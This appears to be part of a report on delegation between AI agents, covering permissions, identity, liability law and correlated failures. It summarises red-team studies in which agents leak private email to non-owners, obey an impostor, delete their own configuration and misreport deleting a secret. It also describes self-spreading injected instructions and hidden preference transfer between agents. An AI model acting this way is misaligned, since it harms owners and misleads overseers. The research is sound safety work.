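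Permission to spend money needs extra care because, unlike permission to read a file, it is used up. If A gives seven brokers €800 each, every grant is below A's limit of €5,000, but together they come to €5,600. A therefore has to deduct each grant from its own balance.

Permissions can also be narrower than access to a whole file or tool. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting an agent to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database without changing them. For routine, reversible tasks, they would give trusted agents standing permissions. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would receive access only when it needs it, in some cases after a human has approved the request, and would lose access when the task ends.

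*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that enforces the rule by checking each action before it happens. When one agent calls another, the software keeps only the tools that the rules for both agents allow, narrows the budget and the accessible memory, and applies security settings at least as strict as the caller's. In the designers' own test, the software intervened on 94.8% of events that broke a policy, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

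Attenuation works best when the delegator knows in advance what the task needs. Knowing this is easy for one customs form but harder when the delegator wants an agent that can use its own judgment. If the €800 truck is gone and the next one costs €850, B has to ask A for permission, even though the owner would have accepted the price. Larger grants avoid such delays but bring back some of the risk that attenuation reduces.

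### Checking authority when an agent acts

Attenuation limits what B and C can do with their own permissions, but A still has all of its rights, and B can still persuade A to use them. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest that before every privileged action, the agent should verify anew that its principal authorizes the request, and should not accept another agent's message as proof.

A hypothetical purchase of server hardware shows why it matters when an agent checks its authority. A company gives its buying agent a limit of $20,000, and the negotiation with a seller's agent lasts several days. During that time, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The buying agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company cannot cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.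 A check just before the agent committed to the deal would have caught the change.

If a company shuts down an orchestrator, its subagents may keep running with the permissions they already have. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shutdown signal should pass down to every subagent, and that each subagent should have a time limit in case the signal fails.

The available controls depend on who governs the agents. A company that runs every agent can impose these checks itself. It can also give each agent its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it, so that agents do not share a login or use an employee's. When agents belong to different companies, the companies have to agree on rules. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared vocabulary, because a field such as "authorised" can mean different things to each side. They also suggest having both agents state the terms before committing,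 and a cooling-off period during which either principal can intervene. On the open internet, where there are no shared rules, they advise treating every other agent as untrusted and limiting what one's own agent can do.

Reid and colleagues present these controls as options to choose from according to the stakes. The companies they consulted rarely designed agents to connect to one another, and those with public-facing agents mostly limited them to narrow tasks. Much of the advice on interactions between different companies' agents therefore covers arrangements that are still uncommon.

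### Two weeks of trying to mislead agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested how agents respond to people who have no authority over them. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and tools. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines and could manage email accounts, receive Discord messages, run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner who administered it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail, and the team wrote up eleven case studies.

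The agents did most of what non-owners asked as long as the request did not look harmful. They listed and transferred files and ran commands, even when the task did nothing for the owner. One researcher told an agent that time was short and got a list of the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. The agent then gave him the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but handed over the whole email containing it, along with bank and medical details.

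The agent refused a request that named something sensitive but granted a differently worded one that had the same result. It also gave little weight to whether the person asking had any right to the owner's mail.

Impersonating the agent's owner worked in one conversation but not in another. When a researcher took the owner's display name in an ongoing conversation, the agent noticed that the user ID did not match and refused to cooperate. In a new private conversation, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. It accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

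In other cases, the agents misreported what they had done or used up their owners' resources. One agent disabled its email program to protect a secret for a non-owner and said it had deleted the secret, but the email containing it was still on the provider's server. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept replying for about an hour. The agents also refused some requests, such as one to transfer their configuration files. One grew suspicious of a stranger who wanted a meeting with its owner and declined to arrange it, but gave away the owner's private email address.

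Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that a failure can happen, which takes only one clear example. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They changed their approach as they went and had no comparison group with stricter settings. The email leak, the disclosure of the Social Security number and the successful impersonation all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but there were no matched trials on the Claude agents, so the results do not show which model is safer.

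The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says the software is not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels. An owner could have prevented some of the failures by following this advice. However, an agent that accepts work from other companies has to read messages from outsiders, so the advice is of limited use in open delegation.

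Nearly all the misleading requests came from people, so the study is good evidence that agents can misjudge who has authority over them, but only indirect evidence about how they respond to requests from other agents.

### Proving whom an agent acts for

Several proposals would let an agent check another agent's authority without relying on the other agent's claims. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for shared systems outside the agents, including ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific design. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another and give an app limited access to their data. One digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records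 what the user has authorised the agent to do.

In the shipment example, A would send its tokens to B with the request. B could confirm that the firm had issued them and that they allowed A to spend up to €900 on freight. This would stop an impostor who only claimed to represent the firm, but not a confused deputy, because an agent that someone has misled still has valid tokens. The tokens show only that the firm gave A authority over a type of action, not that it wants this particular booking.

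Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already let a company link its own agents to accountable people. The standards work for agents of different companies is more recent. Shapira and colleagues point to an initiative that the US standards agency NIST announced in February 2026, whose priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security.

Payments are further along. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Customers with certain cards from two banks can authorise an AI agent to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the transaction. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Card payments are probably easier to start with because banks already identify their customers and can decline a transaction.

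Standards exist for digital credentials that do not depend on a central authority, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organisation that issues them to agents on the open internet. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. An agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no verifiable identity, and nobody can force its owner to get one for it.

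Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because no central service can notify everyone who might rely on it that it is no longer valid. Current systems use credentials that expire quickly instead, but an agent that runs for months then needs new ones repeatedly.

Even when every agent has a valid identity, it may be unclear how many independent parties are involved. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Several agents that vouch for the same broker may therefore all belong to that broker. Linking each agent to a verified principal would expose this, but it would also require people to prove who they are.

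### The cost in privacy and speed

Identity checks leave records. If every handover in the shipment identifies the firm, the broker and the customs agent both learn whom they are working for, and a shared log could reveal the firm's suppliers and customers. Close monitoring can also expose a delegatee's trade secrets.

Cryptography can reduce some of this exposure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a delegatee show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. C could, for example, prove that it added up the declared weights correctly, but the proof would not establish that the owner wanted the shipment.

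A simpler method is to keep private data away from the agents, since instructions to protect it are not enough. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. An agent can work with a placeholder such as "delivery address", while a separate program inserts the real address only for a recipient with the right to see it. B could then book the truck without reading the address, which only the carrier would receive.

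Each extra check also takes time, and checks by people take the most. If ten subagents each take 20 actions that need approval, and a person spends 30 seconds on each action, the approvals take 100 minutes. A cooling-off period causes a different delay, because the carrier may have to hold a truck for a booking that the firm could still cancel.

Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of approval requests may start approving them by reflex. They suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions, such as B's draft booking, to automatic rules and saving human attention for irreversible or unusual ones. If reviewers still get more requests than they can handle, Reid and colleagues would add reviewers, slow the system down or pause the less important agents.

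## Who answers for harm caused by a chain of agents

Suppose the pallet for Norway holds garden lamps with lithium batteries. Agent A copies the product name, "garden lamps", from the firm's catalogue into its request to agent B, and B passes the name to agent C. C's form has a box for hazardous contents, which C leaves blank because nobody has mentioned a hazard. The carrier loads the pallet like any other, the batteries catch fire on a road in Sweden, and the driver is injured. Each agent followed its instructions, but under A's instructions a customs agent is supposed to ask about hazards, while under C's the sender is supposed to report them.

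Traceability concerns whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, responsibility concerns who should have prevented the fire, and liability concerns who pays for it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The records may show every message but not whose job it was to mention the batteries, and the company that should have asked may be bankrupt, so that someone else pays. According to *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating harm done through agents, current practice does not separate what occurred, what caused it and who is answerable.

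### What the records can show

Investigators may be unable to trace a failure to a decisive step because the record is incomplete, because the step is hard to find even in a complete record, or because no single step was decisive.

Records are often incomplete because developers keep logs mainly to reproduce bugs and score tasks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. In a case from *Auditable Agents* (2026), the log shows B's call but not that A started the task. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the same log can fit incompatible accounts of who delegated what. If C's log shows only that a form was filed with B's credential, A may have asked for customs work, or B may have ordered it without being asked.

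Even with a complete record, the decisive step is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested automated methods on expert-labeled failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Newer methods may do better, but the most visible error is still often not the cause. Anyone reading the logs of the lamp shipment would notice C's blank box first, although C had acted reasonably on what it received.

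The lamp shipment may have no decisive step. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the risks of open agent networks to the interaction between agents rather than to separate flaws inside a single model. Each company's log would show its own agent doing what it was built to do. The fault lies in the mismatch between A's instructions and C's, which neither log would record. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge between agents in this way, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

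Blame in such cases is hard to divide. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's causal contribution, κ, as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions were neutralised and everything else stayed the same. If a warning from A, or a question from B or C, would have prevented the fire, κ is 1 for each of the three companies. The contributions add up to 3, so they cannot serve directly as shares of the blame. If someone instead sends a forged form through five agents when one would be enough, neutralising any one agent changes nothing, so κ is 0 for each. *HANSARD* calls the deliberate use of this effect "attribution laundering".

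Hu and colleagues then move from cause to responsibility by counting only parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If a lamp seller could not be expected to know the rules on dangerous goods, but a freight broker and a customs company could, the seller's share falls to zero and the broker and customs company split the responsibility. Any share not assigned to individual parties goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap. The method makes the reasoning explicit, but someone still has to judge what a broker should have foreseen, and logs do not record that. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing agents, likewise separates breach of duty from causation. For example, C might breach a duty by filing late without contributing to the fire.

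Records that follow a task across agents help identify the agent behind a problem. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compared the ordinary records of several agent protocols with records that also linked each agent's authority, the actual recipient, the first use of the authority and the final consequence. The linked records made identification substantially easier. More local detail did not establish causality by itself. In the lamp case, a linked record would connect the catalogue entry, both requests, the blank box and the carrier's loading decision.

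The companies that keep these records may also be the defendants. *AUDITA* therefore uses signed messages that reveal later tampering. *Auditable Agents* describes another method, which hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words so that an auditor with the right key can tell which agent wrote each passage, even after someone has removed the names and logs. Both methods help establish who wrote what, but neither can recover information that nobody recorded.

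### When B vouches for C

The firm may have no access to C's records because its only contract is with the broker. It then has to rely on attestation, which Tomašev and colleagues also call "transitive accountability". For instance, B might sign a report stating that C completed the subtask with a quality score of 0.87. In a longer chain, the same procedure repeats at every link.

The signature prevents the broker, B, from later disowning its statement, which is useful in a dispute, but the statement may still be false. B's check may have been careless, and B has a reason to be lenient because it chose C and gets paid when A accepts the result.

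Adding signatures also does not catch more errors. Suppose B catches 80% of the faults in C's work. If A only verifies B's signature, the other 20% reach A with a valid attestation, and they remain uncaught even if A signs its own report for someone further up. To catch any of them, A has to check the work itself. If A repeats B's check on one task in ten and catches 80% of the faults B missed in those tasks, the share of faults that gets through falls from 20% to 18.4%.

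Independent certification of B's checking could expose a broker that never checks anything. It would not have helped with the lamps, because the fact missing from C's form was already missing from B's request. B could compare the two, find that they matched and honestly report a high score. Catching the omission would have required comparing the form with the contents of the pallet, and no one in the chain had been assigned to do that.

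The proposed system also deals poorly with harm that appears late. The delegatee posts a bond, and the delegator has a fixed period to challenge the result. If the fire starts after that period ends, the delegatee already has its money back. A late discovery still lowers the delegatee's reputation score, but that does not compensate the driver for the hospital bill.

### The shipment in court

Under the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, liability follows the contracts, so the firm claims its losses from the broker, and the broker claims from the customs company. The companies pay because the agents have no money of their own. If the customs company's contract limits its liability to its fee, the broker bears the rest. The driver has no contract with any of the three companies and has to rely on tort law, which covers harm outside contracts, or on product liability.

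*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) divides liability issues into two kinds. Inherent issues come from a single agent's flaws and from how its principal instructs and supervises it. If C invents a tariff code, the injured party can examine C's design and the customs company's supervision. Emergent issues, such as the lamp fire, come from interactions between agents, as when an error spreads or agents collude. The analysis covers US law and systems of up to tens of agents, and it relies on hypothetical cases because few real ones existed.

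**Component parts.** In US law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless the maker substantially participated in the design that made the product defective. Srinivasan, writing in June 2026 for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that this doctrine assumes a fixed list of parts that somebody chose in advance. A's developer never chose C, so it is unclear whether the developer "assembled" anything. C also worked to its specification, so it is hard to call it a defective part. Courts must also first decide whether the software is a product or a service. Gabison and Xian note that this depends on the facts of the case, and that claims about services usually require proof of carelessness.

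An employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, and Gabison and Xian discuss extending this rule to AI agents. The rule does not normally cover independent contractors, so the firm might answer for A but probably not for the broker's agent. Srinivasan argues that the rule fails because nobody authorised the specific chain. This seems too strong, since employers can be liable for acts they never specifically authorised, and even for some they prohibited. The harder problem is that an employer's liability usually does not extend to wrongs committed by another company's agents.

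The firm could also be directly at fault. Gabison and Xian distinguish careless selection, such as choosing an unsuitable agent A, from careless supervision, which is the more likely claim once A chooses other agents. How closely the firm must supervise depends on the risk, so an agent that orders building materials for a library needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

**Joint wrongdoing.** If several companies' carelessness contributed to one injury that a court cannot divide, the court may hold each of them liable for the full amount. The driver can then collect everything from one company, which can try to recover part of it from the others. Srinivasan says a claimant can hardly show which agent caused the harm without a record of each handoff. Gabison and Xian expect courts to turn to joint liability when they cannot separate the causes. Both can be right, because joint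 liability spares the driver from dividing the blame, but the driver usually still has to show that each company did something wrong.

Courts can also relax the burden of proof. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. The Supreme Court of California let him proceed against all the medical staff involved and left it to them to explain what had happened. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts may similarly infer carelessness from the harm when a system of agents is too opaque. If such harms become frequent, courts might even treat using multi-agent systems as a risky activity subject to strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

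*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that failures spreading through well-behaved agents lack the proximate cause that tort law requires, and that collusion between agents may involve no intent that a court can attribute to anyone. The argument about cause is too strong in the case of the lamps, since an injury can have several legal causes and three careless omissions might all count. It is more convincing for harm that appears only in statistics. If thousands of agents each push a price up by a few euros, no single purchase gives anyone a good reason to sue.

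California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the case arose in California, all three companies would lose this defence. Each could still deny that its own agent caused the fire or argue that the others were careless, and the law does not set how liability is divided among them.

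**The EU AI Act.** The Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Authorities can fine companies that breach these duties, but the Act does not provide compensation for the driver. The firm is a deployer of A and has no role under the Act in relation to C. Most of the stricter duties apply to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, and freight booking is probably not one of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that companies supplying the tools agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories, and that providers of high-risk systems must rely largely on contracts to manage these suppliers.

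In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents in high-risk settings. They expected guidelines on those rules to take effect in August 2026. An amending law has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

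EU countries must write the **revised EU Product Liability Directive** into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers injury to people and damage to their private property, so the driver could claim, but the firm could not recover the value of its pallet.

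The directive comes closer than the component parts doctrine to covering chains of agents. If a product's maker controls how a defective component is connected to the product, the makers of both are liable, and authorising a third party to make the connection counts as control. A court would have to decide whether a developer who builds an agent to find its own partners has authorised every connection the agent makes. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Hu and colleagues base part of their legal argument on a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

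The nearest court decisions concern simpler systems, in which no AI agent delegated to another. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority decided whether there had been a legal mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the program. It is not obvious how a court would apply this test to a language model whose developer could not have predicted the particular deal.

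### How liability changes C's behaviour

Liability rules also affect whether anyone prevents the next fire. Suppose the customs company could add a check that compares product names with a list of goods that often contain batteries and queries the sender whenever the hazard box is blank. The check would cost €20,000 a year and prevent one €1 million fire every twenty years, an expected loss of €50,000 a year, so it would save a net €30,000 a year.

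The customs company expects to bear only a third of the loss, or €16,667 a year. It would lose €3,333 by adding the check, so it leaves the check out. The check would save the company money only if it bore more than 40% of the loss (€20,000 ÷ €50,000).

| Rule | Yearly saving to the customs company | Does it add the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies each bear a third | €16,667 | No |
| Strict liability on the customs company alone | €50,000 | Yes |
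| Strict liability on the firm alone | €0 | No |
| Joint liability, and the others later pay their thirds | €16,667 | No |
| Joint liability, and the others are bankrupt | €50,000 | Yes |
| Full liability with insurance at a fixed premium | €0 | No |
| Full liability with a premium that falls by the loss prevented | €50,000 | Yes |

Strict liability helps only if it raises the customs company's share above 40%. The third row illustrates Gabison and Xian's point that putting liability only on the orchestrator gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. Joint liability makes the driver more likely to be paid, but its effect on the customs company depends on how the companies divide the cost afterwards.

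A rule based on carelessness could also work. The check costs less than the loss it prevents, so a court with all the facts might well find the customs company careless and make it pay everything. But the driver has to prove the carelessness. If the company expects that proof to succeed in fewer than 40% of cases and pays nothing in the rest, it will again skip the check. Better records would make carelessness easier to prove, which would change the company's decision even if the law stayed the same.

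Making the customs company pay for everything is not always best. If the firm could prevent the same fires for €500 by adding battery information to its catalogue, making someone else spend €20,000 would be wasteful. Gabison and Xian cite the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. The customs company may also be too small for liability to have much effect. If it has only €200,000 in assets, that is the most it can lose in a €1 million fire. Its average loss would then be €10,000 a year, so even sole liability would not make the check worthwhile. Compulsory insurance could solve this if the insurer can see whether the check is in place and sets the premium accordingly.

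A contract could produce the same result without a change in the law. The firm and the broker each save €16,667 a year if the customs company adds the check. If each pays the customs company €5,000 a year, the firm and the broker each gain €11,667, and the customs company gains €6,667. But the companies have to know about each other and about the risk beforehand, and the firm may not know that C exists.

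"Liability firebreaks", another proposal from Tomašev and colleagues, would partly deal with this. At set points in a chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. If the broker accepts liability, it faces the whole €50,000 and has good reason to pay for the customs company's check. If it stops and asks instead, the owner may approve a chain that he cannot inspect. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into chains merely to absorb liability, using Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

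### Whether to require logs by law

Srinivasan wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise. Under her proposal, every handoff would create a record of which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also proposes a common standard for agent identity and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible unless it shows otherwise. Citing experience with automated trading and decentralised finance, she argues that investigators cannot reliably reconstruct a chain of failures unless the infrastructure records it from the start.

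The case for waiting rests partly on businesses' long experience with subcontractors. A builder who hires an electrician answers to the client under one contract and claims against the electrician under another, and both carry insurance. Courts worked out these rules gradually and can extend them to companies that use agents, as *Ybarra* and *Moffatt* suggest. Companies can also require logging in their contracts, and insurers can refuse to cover those that keep no records. A detailed mandate might lock in the wrong technical standard. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) sets out one way to record delegation and the user's intent, but it is an early draft that expires in November 2026 unless renewed.

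The comparison with builders is weaker when it comes to records. Subcontractors leave orders, invoices and signed receipts because they need them to do business, whereas agents can complete a deal without leaving a record that a court could use. Companies also have a reason not to keep good logs, which may become evidence against them. The EU directive only partly removes this incentive, because a court can order a company to hand over existing evidence but not a log it never kept. Hu and colleagues see a similar problem in safety testing. Everyone in an open market benefits when someone tests how agents work together, but the company that runs the tests pays for them, so each company prefers to leave them to others.

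Gabison and Xian take a position between the two. They think contracts should divide the risk, but courts and lawmakers must first clarify who is liable when there is no contract. Within one company, or between long-standing partners, a general logging mandate would help little because the parties can already demand records from each other. It would help most where agents from different companies deal with each other without prior arrangement, and where the harm may fall on someone outside the deal, like the driver. That kind of delegation still appears to be rare, so a narrow duty to log handoffs between companies would be a small burden now. It would be harder to introduce once many incompatible systems were in use.

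## How one fault can reach many agents at once

The battery fire in the shipment example involved one pallet, but a customs agent that works for hundreds of brokers could leave the same box blank on every form. The total harm therefore also depends on how many agents and shipments a fault affects.

A fault can reach many agents through a shared cause, such as the same model, tool or data. If a developer's update makes a model misread European dates, every freight agent on that model starts booking trucks for the wrong day, even if the agents have never exchanged a message. A fault can also spread from one agent to another. A customs agent might wrongly tell the agent that hired it that lamps never need a hazard declaration. The hiring agent saves this in its notes and repeats it to the next customs agent it hires.

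Failures from a shared cause usually start at about the same time, while failures that spread from one agent to another follow the messages between them. Cutting contact between agents stops the spread but doesn't fix a shared cause, such as a bad update. Some cases look like spread but have a shared cause. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) warns that many agents read the same websites and code repositories, so something harmful in one of these could make all the agents misbehave.

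### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose n agents each handle one shipment a day, and each fails with probability q. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. The share of agents that fail on a given day has an average of q and a variance of

q(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows, because unrelated failures average out. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below q(1 − q)ρ, however many agents there are. The table gives the results for 10,000 agents that each fail 1% of the time.

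| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the share that fails | Independent agents that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 percentage points | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 percentage points | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 percentage points | 2.5 |

Every row averages 100 failures a day, but the bad days differ greatly. With no correlation, between about 70 and 130 agents fail on almost every day. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that no agents fail on ten days out of eleven and about 1,090 fail on the remaining day. If rival brokers can take over 300 shipments a day, they can cover all the failures in the first case, but in the second, about 790 shipments would still be stranded on the bad day.

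The correlation does not determine how bad the worst day is. The same values of q and ρ also fit a network in which about 90 agents fail on an ordinary day and all 10,000 fail about once in a thousand days. An operator with one year of records would probably not have seen all the agents fail on the same day, and would conclude that the failures were unrelated.

A shared model does have one advantage here, which is that a single correction from the developer can repair every agent at once.

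### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic saw agents running on the same model behave very much alike. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch (a separate line of changes) named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, each agent in a swarm had to build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

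Identical branch names do little harm, but identical behaviour caused more trouble when agents shared a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place in the job queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often makes sense for a single agent but not when every agent does it. The variance formula does not cover this case well. It treats each agent's failure rate as fixed, but here the rate rose because so many agents acted alike.

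Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The experiments it describes had no human comparison group. The queue figures come from a single run, so they don't show how often such a flood would happen.

### Models from different companies

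Using models from several companies should reduce the correlation between agents' errors, but probably by less than the number of companies suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

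The same study simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

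*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the correlation researchers find between models can change drastically depending on what they count as independence and which models and questions they compare. For example, two models may agree on a wrong answer because it would tempt almost anyone. The shared error still harms a network of agents, but switching to another model would not prevent it.

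*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

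In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models using a stricter baseline, which accounts for how often other models choose each question's wrong answers. They first measured how differently the models wrote by compressing two models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and together. If the combined file is hardly larger than one of the separate files, the answers share many patterns. Pairs that wrote more differently made fewer shared errors on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. The link was modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22) but appeared on all ten tests. Comparing the answers by meaning did not separate the pairs in this way.

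*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same small model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. Training models on which of two answers people prefer may be part of the cause. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a smaller version of one model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. The questions had only two possible answers and targeted common misconceptions, which may have inflated these correlations.

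These correlations should not be used directly in the table for the 10,000 freight agents, because the models in the studies answered hard questions and were often wrong, whereas the freight agents fail on 1% of routine jobs. The studies do show that using a different supplier does not by itself reduce ρ to zero.

### Spread from agent to agent

How far a fault spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes it. One case leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which is 2 cases at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the fault can reach much of the network, though a single case may still die out by chance. In a standard epidemic model with random contacts, a fault that takes hold eventually reaches 58% of agents at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2.

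Suppose an affected agent hands over r tasks a day to new agents, each handover passes on the fault with probability p, and someone repairs the agent after D days. The agent then passes the fault to an average of R = p × r × D other agents. With p = 0.1, four handovers a day and five days until repair, R is 2. This average can mislead, because a customs agent with hundreds of clients can pass on a fault far more often than a typical agent.

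The probability p may also change as the fault spreads. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents tend to side with what they see as the majority, and that a few hostile agents could push a group into a position it kept after the manipulation stopped. A false claim might therefore spread slowly at first, then faster once enough agents accept it, and removing its source might not undo the damage.

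In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or instruction and pass it on. A language model rewrote the messages over many rounds, and the researchers kept those that spread best. In one setup, agents met in pairs and lost their working memory between meetings, so a message survived only if an agent saved it in a file.

The message usually ended up in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. Agents with the message in that file infected their partner in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. If p is the chance of infection per meeting, the message spreads when each agent meets more than 1/p others, because each infected agent then infects more than one other on average (R is above 1). At these rates, two meetings per agent would be enough in the first case and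 six in the second.

The researchers tried four instructions, including one to save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency and one to delete a user's files. All four spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted them completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, so a more capable model is not always safer.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions prevented almost all infections, even when the researchers refined the messages to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the message. In a copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, the messages spread only when a malicious install script helped. The researchers also found no messages that had spread very successfully on the real Moltbook. They consider the risk "real but currently limited".

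This is good evidence that people can now block messages that carry instructions to spread. An ordinary error, such as C's false claim about lamps, carries no such instructions. B repeats it because giving customs information is part of its job, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not make B suspicious. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test this kind of error. Such an error appears to have spread during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when, according to *Interactive Alignment* (2026), later agents accepted an earlier agent's mistaken idea of how their task would be scored. Tomašev and colleagues expect a wide zone of indifference to let subtle misunderstandings travel quickly down long chains.

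A filter that searches messages for harmful content may also miss a hidden influence. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used numbers that happen to shift a model's preferences. Liking the number 613, for instance, made one small model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to pass this preference along the chain. They then asked each agent for its favourite animal, and excluded the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal.

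The effect weakened along the chain but did not disappear. On average, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did after a conversation about random numbers, and the sixth agent named it about twice as often. The effect at the sixth agent was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals. In a second experiment, which used three agents, the researchers compared numbers chosen to make answers more truthful with numbers chosen to make them less truthful. Accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points.

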